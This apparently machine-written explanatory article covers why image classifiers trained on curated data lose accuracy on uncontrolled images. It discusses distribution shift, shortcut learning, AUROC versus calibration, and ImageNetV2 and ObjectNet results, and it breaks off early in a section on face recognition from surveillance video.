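# How computer vision models trained on curated images perform on uncontrolled real-world images

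## What makes an image curated, and how a loss of accuracy is measured

Computer vision models take a digital image and return a judgement about it, such as the name of an object, the identity of a face or the probability of a disease. Nearly all of them today are neural networks. Developers train a network on many images paired with correct answers, called labels, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, and then score it on images kept out of training. In many fields both sets of images come from one curated collection, meaning that somebody chose the subjects, framed them alike, threw out the bad pictures and settled the labels. Users later apply the model to images that nobody has prepared in this way, such as a face caught by a street camera or a radiograph from another hospital's machine. Accuracy often falls on these images, sometimes steeply and sometimes hardly at all, and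 subtracting one percentage from another is not enough to measure the loss.

### What curation takes out of an image

Curation can involve selecting subjects, cropping and aligning the picture, fixing the camera and lighting, discarding unusable pictures, and agreeing on labels. Each step removes some variation from the training data. Few datasets are curated to the same degree at every step.

Passport portraits are among the most standardised photographs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency behind the common format of travel documents, requires passport face images to follow an ISO/IEC encoding standard and gives advice on photography in a separate technical report, according to *Deep Data Hiding for ICAO-Compliant Face Images* (2025). The ISO/IEC standard also has its own quality criteria. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) lists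 requirements on lighting, pose, expression, position, focus and resolution, among others. The rules exclude pictures with other people, turned heads, off-centre faces, shadows, background scenery, closed eyes or covered faces. The label is the person's name, which normally comes from an office that has checked it against other documents.

Chest radiographs are filtered differently. *VinDr-CXR* (2020) describes a public dataset that began with more than 100,000 images from the archives of two Vietnamese hospitals. An automatic classifier then removed other types of scan, other body parts, low-quality images and images in the wrong orientation. Three radiologists independently labelled each of the 15,000 training images, and five had to reach a consensus on each of the 3,000 test images, so the test labels do not show the disagreement among radiologists found in ordinary practice. The images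 came from scanners by at least eight manufacturers, but a model trained on them learns only from patients at two hospitals.

In industrial inspection, a fixture holds a part, such as a metal bracket, at the same angle every time under a fixed lamp and camera, which removes rotation, clutter and daylight. The operator retakes any blurred frame. Subject selection is also unusual in this field. MVTec AD, a common benchmark with 15 categories of objects and textures, has only flawless items in its training set and keeps all the defects for the test set, according to *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images* (2022). The model has to learn what normal items look like and flag departures from them, so it can mistake a harmless change that no training image contained, such as a new reflection, for a defect. The later MVTec AD 2 includes some of this variation,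 with photographs of each object under several lighting conditions, according to *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026).

The way images are collected also biases a dataset. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) separates capture bias, which comes from the device and the photographer's preferred viewpoint and lighting, from label bias, which arises because people name similar things differently. It adds a "negative bias" that depends on which other categories a dataset contains. In 2011 Torralba and Efros proposed testing for dataset bias by training a model to guess which dataset an image came from. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) recounts that Liu and He later repeated this test with much larger and more diverse datasets. Modern networks still did very well, which suggests that larger datasets are still biased.

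### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images or labels a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. It occurs whenever Pₛ(X, Y) ≠ Pₜ(X, Y), where X is an image, Y is its label, P(X, Y) is how often that combination occurs, and s and t denote the source (training) and target data. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard notation for the ways this can happen.

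- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs: Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. A new scanner produces darker images, but an expert would give each image the same label as before.
- Label shift is a change in the label proportions: Pₛ(Y) ≠ Pₜ(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. A dataset may be half diseased and a screening clinic 5% diseased, with the disease looking identical in both. Doctors would say that the case mix differs.
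- Concept shift is a change in the relation between the two: Pₛ(Y | X) ≠ Pₜ(Y | X). A revised guideline moves the line between mild and moderate disease, and the same image now gets a different label.

These categories are less distinct in practice. Label shift, for example, also changes the probability of disease given an image. Suppose a certain shadow is nine times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. If half the patients have the disease, someone with the shadow has a 90% chance of having it. If 5% do, Bayes' rule gives (0.05 × 9) / (0.05 × 9 + 0.95), or about 32%. Anyone who knows the new proportion of diseased patients can make that correction, but there is no such formula for concept shift, which Abdelsamea and colleagues rank as the most severe kind. They also list a "conditional shift", in which P(X | Y) changes because a disease looks different in another population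 or on another device.

Medical researchers often use more concrete names for types of shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses acquisition shift for a change in the scanner or protocol, prevalence shift for a change in the share of diseased patients, and annotation shift for a change in the labelling policy. It also treats curation as a source of shift. If S = 1 marks the selected images, the training data follow P(X, Y | S = 1), whereas the data in deployment follow P(X, Y). Rejecting noisy scans has much the same effect as an acquisition shift, and filtering by disease has the effect of a prevalence shift.

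Castro and colleagues say that selection for curated benchmark datasets depends on the image and its label together. Such selection can create associations that do not exist outside the dataset. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 scans, 100 of them diseased. Half of the diseased scans and half of the healthy ones are blurred, so blur is unrelated to disease. The curators keep all 100 diseased scans because they are scarce, but only the 450 sharp healthy ones. In the curated set, all 50 blurred scans are diseased, compared with 50 of the 500 sharp scans. A model trained on this set could therefore learn to treat blur as a sign of disease.

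### Held-out tests, external validation and altered images

Developers usually check a model with a held-out test, in which they split their collection at random, train on one portion and score the model on the other. A good score supports predictions only about future images from the same source. In the blurred-scan example, the held-out images would have gone through the same selection as the training images, so the bad rule would score well. Castro and colleagues add that using one test set repeatedly during development leaks information about it into the model, which makes the model's scores steadily less realistic.

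External validation means testing the finished model on data from a site that supplied none of its training data. (This is easily confused with a "validation set", the machine-learning term for the images used to tune a model during development.) An external site has its own equipment, patients and labelling habits, so a drop in the model's score there may reflect several kinds of shift at once. Good performance at one external site also does not guarantee good performance at another.

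Researchers can build a shifted test set by collecting new images or altering existing ones. New images give a natural shift, in which viewpoint, background, camera and subject may all change at once. Altering an image with software, for example by adding noise or blur or darkening it, gives a synthetic corruption. The label usually stays valid, the researcher controls the strength of the corruption, and comparing the two versions of an image isolates the effect of a single change. However, such a test includes only the changes that somebody thought to program, so doing well on synthetic blur is weaker evidence that a model will handle a new camera than that it will handle blur.

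### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to what the label means. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

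At least three rules solve the original task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would do equally well on a held-out test with the same layout. Nothing in the training images favours shape, though people find it the obvious answer. The model's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken the position shortcut.

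In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the wider problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.30 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4. But at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once if D = 10, compared with about 12% if D = 4.

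Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this, so they are more open to the same ambiguity. To show this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made in training) or a similarly minor detail. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them "stress tests", such as altered images, an unfamiliar camera or separate subgroups of patients. The copies performed differently on these tests in every application examined, including ordinary object recognition and medical imaging.

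Underspecification differs from a failure that the training data force on a model. If a misleading feature improves held-out accuracy, as blur did above, training favors that feature in every copy of the model, and the copies should fail in similar ways. With underspecification, some copies may perform well on the new images while others do not, and the held-out score can't be used to identify the better ones. The two problems can occur together.

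A one-point advantage on new images is weak evidence that one model is better than another if each was trained only once. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) simulated comparisons in which each model's score varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a typical figure in the medical imaging studies it consulted. A larger test set reduces the noise from the choice of test images but not the variation between seeds. Under the paper's assumptions, even an unlimited test set would require a gap of about 2.3 points to bring the chance of a wrong ranking below 5%, and the paper suggests more than 3 points in practice. Its estimates of seed variation come from datasets of a few hundred images, so the threshold may be too strict for large datasets.

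### What theory can guarantee

Learning theory does have a general result on how much worse a model can get. Domain adaptation is the study of carrying a model from a source to a target distribution, and its classical bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a two-class classifier h:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ

The left side is the error rate on target images, and εₛ(h) is the error rate on source images. The distance d compares the two sets of images without using their labels. Any two classifiers of the type under consideration disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and ½d is the largest possible gap between those fractions across all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that type can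 achieve.

Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On target images, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. This disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on target images than on source images, where it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

However, d is unknown without target images. It can be estimated from unlabelled ones by training a classifier to tell source images from target images, which is essentially the guess-the-dataset test of Torralba and Efros. Networks are so good at that test that the estimate may be close to its maximum. If the two sets are perfectly separable, ½d equals 1, so the bound on the error rate is above 100% and therefore useless. The estimate also needs a lot of images. The full theorem has another term for sampling error, which grows with the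 VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. At a VC dimension of 1,000, which is tiny for a neural network, that term alone stays above 1 until there are roughly 440,000 unlabelled images from each set.

The joint error λ is a bigger problem because calculating it requires labels for the target images, and anyone with enough of those can measure the target error directly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes λ as usually intractable to compute and the bound as loose in many cases. The paper's alternative replaces λ with the distance between the correct labelling rules of the two domains, which is also unknown for unlabelled images.

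The bound is therefore useful mainly as a list of conditions for good performance on new images: the model must do well on its source images, the new images must resemble them in ways that matter to the classifier, and a single rule must work for both. The bound limits how large the error can be but does not predict it. It gives no usable number for images that nobody has yet seen, so the evidence has to come from testing.

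### AUROC, thresholds and calibration

Most models that answer a yes-or-no question produce a score, often between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose a threshold, known as the operating point, to turn that score into a decision. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives, such as diseased patients, that score at or above the threshold. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that score below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but usually lowers specificity, and the right balance depends on the use. A tool that decides which patients a doctor sees first needs very high sensitivity, and false alarms are acceptable.

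Because the threshold is a matter of choice, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on it. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) writes it as P[h(X) ≥ h(X′) | Y = 1, Y′ = −1]. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, any transformation that preserves this order leaves it unchanged, however far the scores move.

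Suppose a model scores five diseased and five healthy patients, and its threshold is 0.50. The clinic then buys a new camera, and every score drops by 0.30.

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, diseased | 0.90, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Scores, healthy | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.00 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity at 0.50 | 100% | 20% |
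| Specificity at 0.50 | 80% | 100% |
| Average score | 0.565 | 0.265 |

There are 25 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one, and the diseased patient scores higher in 24 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96 both before and after the change. But with the new camera, the model misses four of the five diseased patients. Accuracy can mislead even more. In a population where 5% are diseased, each camera's sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 81% with the old camera and 96% with the new one, so a clinic that tracked only accuracy would think the model had improved.

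The average score shows a loss of calibration, which is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among images that a calibrated model scores at 0.8, about 80% are positive. In the table half the patients are diseased, so the average should be near 0.5, and 0.265 is far too low. AUROC does not measure calibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) says AUROC is somewhat robust to changing label proportions, but objects to this omission and to its inability to account for one type of error being worse than the other. Roberts and colleagues would still report AUROC, along with other measures, including how much sensitivity and specificity change between two datasets, averaged over all thresholds.

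Replacing a scanner or updating its software can shift scores in a similar way. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warn that a threshold may fail on new data even when AUROC has not fallen. In the example, changing the threshold to 0.20 restores the original sensitivity and specificity, but finding that threshold normally requires labelled images from the new camera. Roschewitz and colleagues avoid the need for labels by adjusting the new scores until their overall distribution matches that of the old scores.

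Matching scores like this assumes that the share of diseased patients has stayed the same. If that share has fallen from half to 5%, most scores should be low, and forcing them back to the old distribution would push healthy patients over the threshold. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) makes the more general point that corrections for acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift. A hospital that notices its scores drifting therefore has to identify the kind of shift before correcting for it.

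## Everyday objects: ImageNet classifiers on newly collected photographs

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as "goldfish" and "throne". For more than a decade it has been the standard test for models that name everyday objects. Its creators searched Flickr and other sites for each category, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the photographs that matched. They kept only those that a convincing majority of workers had picked. Researchers usually compare models on the same 50,000 held-out images. By the late 2010s they had tested so many models this way that the scores might partly have reflected tuning to those images, and they needed new photographs to check.

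### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr that were uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is the image's selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both. They then chose ten new images per category to match the originals' distribution of selection frequencies. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new ones came from that range. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000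 images.

Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues equate the loss to about five years of progress. Random variation in which 10,000 images were chosen accounts for only about one point either way.

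If tuning to the old test set were to blame, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because their developers had tuned them more. In fact, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old images therefore corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and found a steeper slope of 1.69. They do not rule out overfitting altogether, since tuning that inflated every model's old score by the same amount would not change the slope.

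They thought the selection of images was the most likely cause. They used different rules to draw two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and removed wrongly labelled images from all three sets.

| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet's frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
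| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-selected images per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs from the same website changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the most and least accurate post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study. In the same measurements, the original ImageNet photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly lower than ImageNetV2's. ImageNetV2 should therefore have been no harder than the original, but the models were less accurate on it.

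### A bias in the replication

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the puzzle to noise in the selection frequencies. They compare it to matching coins from two piles, one of fair coins and one of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will land heads all ten times and appear to match the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

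Ten workers' judgements give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Most of the unfiltered Flickr photographs were poor examples of their category, so if one scored 0.75, its score was probably too high by chance. The same score was probably too low for an ImageNet photograph, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out the poor examples. Matching the two datasets on measured frequency therefore made ImageNetV2's images less recognisable than ImageNet's.

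Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model to calculate this bias. If n workers judge each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the intended distribution of frequencies and the rest follows the unfiltered pool, where α and β describe how frequencies are spread in the pool. If α and β are both 2, the share that follows the intended distribution is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40, but no finite number of workers removes the bias completely.

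They then had 40 workers judge each ImageNetV2 image and a sample of the originals. The originals now averaged 85.2% and the new images 80.7%, reversing the earlier order. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the team screened its workers more strictly. The first team's data support the same conclusion. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' judgements per image instead of ten, the accuracy loss grew from 12 to 14 points.

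To see how much of the loss this bias explained, they reweighted ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet's selection frequencies. Using the new measurements uncorrected reduced the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7, but noise in those measurements left some bias. A standard statistical correction reduced the loss to 4.6 points, and explicitly modeling the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

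The slope of the line also fell, to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the corrected data no longer show that models gain more than one point on the new test for each point they gain on the old one. This weakens one of the arguments against overfitting as the cause of the drop. Some of the remaining 3.6-point drop could come from overfitting, a real difference between the photographs, or biases that the correction missed, such as some workers being stricter than others.

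The reply changes the explanation for the loss, but the models are no more accurate on the new photographs. Around eight points of the loss came from images that fewer people recognise as examples of their category. When someone points a phone at an object, no workers filter out such images, so the uncorrected figure may be closer to what a phone user would experience.

### Photographs taken to order

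ImageNetV2 still consisted of pictures that people had chosen to share online, which tend to show objects in typical positions and places. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app described each object in a few words, usually without an example picture, to avoid steering workers towards a particular kind. It then specified a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, with an on-screen box showing how to turn the object. The app chose these settings at random to stop models from using them to guess the object's name.

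The team received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers, checked each one by hand and kept 50,000. About 23% of the submissions were photographs of screens, taken by workers who did not have the object. The team discarded these because models recognise them very easily. It told its checkers to reject only clear violations, to avoid favouring pictures that are easy for people. The 313 categories cover household objects that are safe and easy to move, which excludes objects such as beds and fire alarms.

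ObjectNet and ImageNet share 113 categories. On these, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap remained large. Barbu and colleagues attribute the gap to ObjectNet's unfamiliar rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. Further training on ObjectNet images, which the dataset's licence forbids for other users, brought only small gains, so the problem was not a superficial feature that a model could quickly adapt to.

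Borji's *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) offers another explanation for part of the loss. An ImageNet photograph usually shows one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show several. (Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, with many backgrounds that are not especially cluttered.) A model shown a kitchen counter gets no credit for naming the kettle if the label is "banana". Researchers often allow five guesses for this reason, but that makes some categories too easy. For example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model can list them all without telling them apart.

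Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images in the shared categories and ran older networks on the cropped pictures. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the ObjectNet paper, which is roughly a quarter to a third of the drop from ImageNet. The gain was 20 to 30 points over Borji's own results on the whole images with the same code. Those results were lower than the published ones, possibly because Borji did not use data augmentation at test time (combining a model's answers on several altered copies of an image). Adding 25 points to the best published ObjectNet results would still not have closed the gap with ImageNet.

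Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% on whole images to 70% on crops, the clearest example of the effect of cropping. Borji applied 14 kinds of synthetic corruption, including blur, noise and fog, to 1,130 ObjectNet images, and all three networks tested did better on the crops at every level of severity.

Cropping is a form of curation, though, because the person who drew these boxes already knew what the object was. A working system would first need an object detector to find the object, and the detector's mistakes would add to the classifier's. Some images would remain difficult after cropping. Borji found many that are hard even for people, and models and people tended to find the same images easy or hard.

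### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship that Recht and colleagues found is common. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on images like their training data with their accuracy on images that differed from it. The two were strongly correlated for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. The pattern held across model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. Where it holds, a model that beats another on the curated test nearly always beats it on the new images too, even if both lose a lot of accuracy.

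Recht and colleagues suggest how such a line could arise, though they offer their model only as an illustration. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, averaging over the images gives

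accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides, which statisticians call putting accuracy on a probit scale, leaves a quantity that rises in a straight line with skill. This is true for any test set of this kind, so a model's probit accuracy on one is a linear function of its probit accuracy on another:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, u is 1 and v is negative. With v = −0.35, a model that scored 60% on the old images gets 46% on the new ones, one that scored 80% gets 69%, and one that scored 95% gets 90%. The same increase in difficulty lowers their scores by 14, 11 and 5 points. A strong model can therefore lose fewer points than a weak one without special resistance to the shift.

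A fair measure of robustness has to account for a model's standard accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy expected from its standard score, based on the results of other models. On a graph of shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, it is the model's height above the fitted line. The paper fits its lines on a transformed scale, but the straight line for ImageNetV2 illustrates the idea.

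For a standard model that scores 75% on ImageNet, the line predicts a score of 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63%, on ImageNetV2. Suppose the model scores exactly that, so its effective robustness is zero. Its developers then try two ways to make it more robust.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Change on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 0 | |
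| Method A | 70.0% | 61.0% | 57.5% | +3.5 | −2.0 |
| Method B | 76.0% | 66.0% | 64.2% | +1.8 | +3.0 |

Method A has the higher effective robustness but makes the model worse on both sets of images. The paper therefore also uses relative robustness (last column), the change in accuracy on the shifted images that a method causes. A useful method needs both to be positive. Few of the 204 models in the study achieved that, and none had large values of both. Borji notes that the study also found that robustness to synthetic corruptions was a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts, and that larger, more diverse training data helped but did not close the gap.

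The line does not appear everywhere. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some of the synthetic corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, an altered version of CIFAR-10, and for Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of tissue images. In such cases, a better score on familiar images is a poor reason to choose one model over another. D'Amour and colleagues saw a similar problem when equally accurate copies of a model performed differently under stress tests. Miller and colleagues propose a theory in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance, or how features vary together. This theory may explain a missing line after the fact, but anyone using a new kind of image still has to test several models on it to find out whether there is a line.

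### Larger and more varied training data

Most of the networks above learned from ImageNet's training set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of web images paired with their captions. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes an image's list similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the model compares its list with the list for each category name and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the categories.

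*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model of this type, which Meta trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million captioned videos. Its largest version scores 85.4% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ImageNetV2. The 2019 line predicts 74.6% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is 5.6 points. This prediction extends the line slightly to reach a model this accurate, but the choice of scale matters little. A probit line through AlexNet and the best model of 2019 predicts about 75.4%, which still leaves a gain of nearly five points.

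Results on ObjectNet have changed more. The same model scores 88.2% on the 113 categories shared with ImageNet, which is higher than its ImageNet score, even though nobody cropped the pictures to the object. The two scores are not directly comparable because ImageNet has far more categories that a model can confuse. On all 313 ObjectNet categories, the model scores 79.0%. Still, the best models no longer typically show the 40-point drop seen in 2019.

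More data is only part of the reason. The smallest Perception Encoder, with about a twentieth as many adjustable numbers in its image network, also learned from the 5.4 billion pairs. It scores 78.4% on ImageNet but only 71.9% on the shared ObjectNet categories, so it loses 6.5 points where the largest version gains 2.8. (The largest also takes in sharper images, which may account for some of the difference.)

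Bolya and colleagues tested how training methods affect accuracy by changing one part of the training at a time, using the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs and roughly the same computing power. Five of the changes, including larger batches and a final stage with higher-resolution images, together added 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.0 points to average accuracy across six test sets, including ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. Heavier random cropping, changes of brightness and mirror-image flips then raised ObjectNet accuracy by another 2.4 points. Training on videos helped most on the difficult sets, raising ObjectNet accuracy by about one point but leaving ImageNetV2 accuracy unchanged.

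Researchers disagree about whether such results show that CLIP-type models can handle unfamiliar images, because few test images may be unfamiliar to a model trained on billions of pictures from the web. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 both came largely from public websites, so such a model could have been trained on the same photographs or similar ones. Barbu and colleagues mention an earlier case of overlap, between ImageNet and a popular dataset of birds, which cast doubt on some published results. They put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that people could search for copies in training sets.

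ObjectNet is less exposed to this objection because its photographs did not exist online before the project. But they have been public since 2019, and the web has plenty of other pictures of chairs lying on their sides. Exposure to similar images cannot be the whole explanation, since models trained on the same pairs in the fixed-data experiments had quite different levels of robustness. It could still be part of the explanation, because a larger or better-trained model may also memorize more of its training data. Separating the two effects would require removing the similar images from the training data and retraining the model.

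For somebody choosing a model, the dispute over what counts as generalisation matters mainly when the images are of a kind rare on the web. A model trained on millions of pictures of mugs is useful to a shop that wants to recognise ordinary mugs, however the dispute is settled.

### Homes around the world and wild species

Bolya and colleagues also report results on two collections that are closer to particular uses. Dollar Street contains photographs of household items from homes across many countries and income levels. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals for the model to identify by species. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for five models, with ObjectNet scores for the 113 shared categories.

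| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Dollar Street | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-C | 83.2% | 80.6% | 58.2% | 19.4% |
| SigLIP2, large | 83.1% | 84.4% | 57.6% | 26.7% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 83.5% | 84.7% | 59.6% | 35.3% |
| SigLIP2, largest | 85.0% | 88.0% | 59.3% | 31.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 88.2% | 62.3% | 41.1% |

The models do much worse on Dollar Street than on ObjectNet, although both consist of photographs taken in homes. Geography may be one reason, since a stove or a toothbrush can look different in another country, but the two collections also have different categories and labels. An average over all homes hides any difference between regions, so a developer planning to release a product in several countries would need a separate score for each country.

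ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts even how the models rank on iNaturalist. The first three models are within half a point of each other on ImageNet but range from 19.4% to 35.3% on iNaturalist. The largest SigLIP2 beats the second-largest Perception Encoder by 1.5 points on ImageNet but trails it by almost four on iNaturalist. Vocabulary may explain some of this, since a zero-shot model has to know a species' name as well as recognise the animal. Training a classifier on top of each model with labelled photographs might produce a different order again.

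### Multimodal models in 2026

Many people now show their photographs to multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. These models often contain an image network like the ones above, connected to a language model. Users ask them for more than the name of an object, and recent tests also cover more than naming objects.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some questions are text only and others include an image. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four close variants, each based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries.

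The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The stricter score is the relevant one for a company processing thousands of photographs without checking the answers. All five models could solve every group of questions at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

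Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, probably because reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model missed in the image, such as a faint wisp of steam.

Counting seems to be a particular weakness. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), another visual benchmark from November, models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and for 61.8% of the counting questions, no model tested gave the correct answer. The best score for reading text in images was 45.3%. These scores are far lower than those of Kelly and colleagues, which shows how much a score depends on the questions researchers choose. Neither benchmark is a random sample of the photographs people take, so neither gives the error rate an ordinary user should expect.

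No model led on every ability in *HumanSightBench*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, did worse than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour. Someone who needs a model to count stock on a shelf would therefore learn more from testing models on a few hundred labelled photographs of that shelf than from the overall scores.

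## Face recognition: from portraits to street cameras

A face recognition system estimates whether two images show the same person. The ImageNet classifiers assigned images to categories they had been trained on, but a face recognition system normally compares people who were not in its training data. One image is usually curated, such as a passport photograph or a police mugshot. The other may come from a phone, an airport kiosk or a street camera, and its source strongly affects the error rate.

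### From a video frame to a match

Most face recognition systems work in five steps. They find the face in the picture, crop and align it, turn it into a list of numbers called an embedding, compare this with a stored embedding, and declare a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A blurred or turned face can cause errors at every step.

Face detectors can miss faces entirely in surveillance footage. In *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) filmed people indoors with a CCTV camera and ran a common detector, MTCNN, on the footage. In some frames it missed the face and marked a hand or a toe instead. *DaliID* (2023) reports that MTCNN found only 7.28 million of the about 15 million marked faces in IJB-S, a benchmark of surveillance video. *Recurrent Embedding Aggregation Network for Video Face Recognition*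 (2019) reports 9 million faces detected out of 16 million on the same benchmark. Because people stay in view for many frames, a system that misses half the faces may still detect most of the people.

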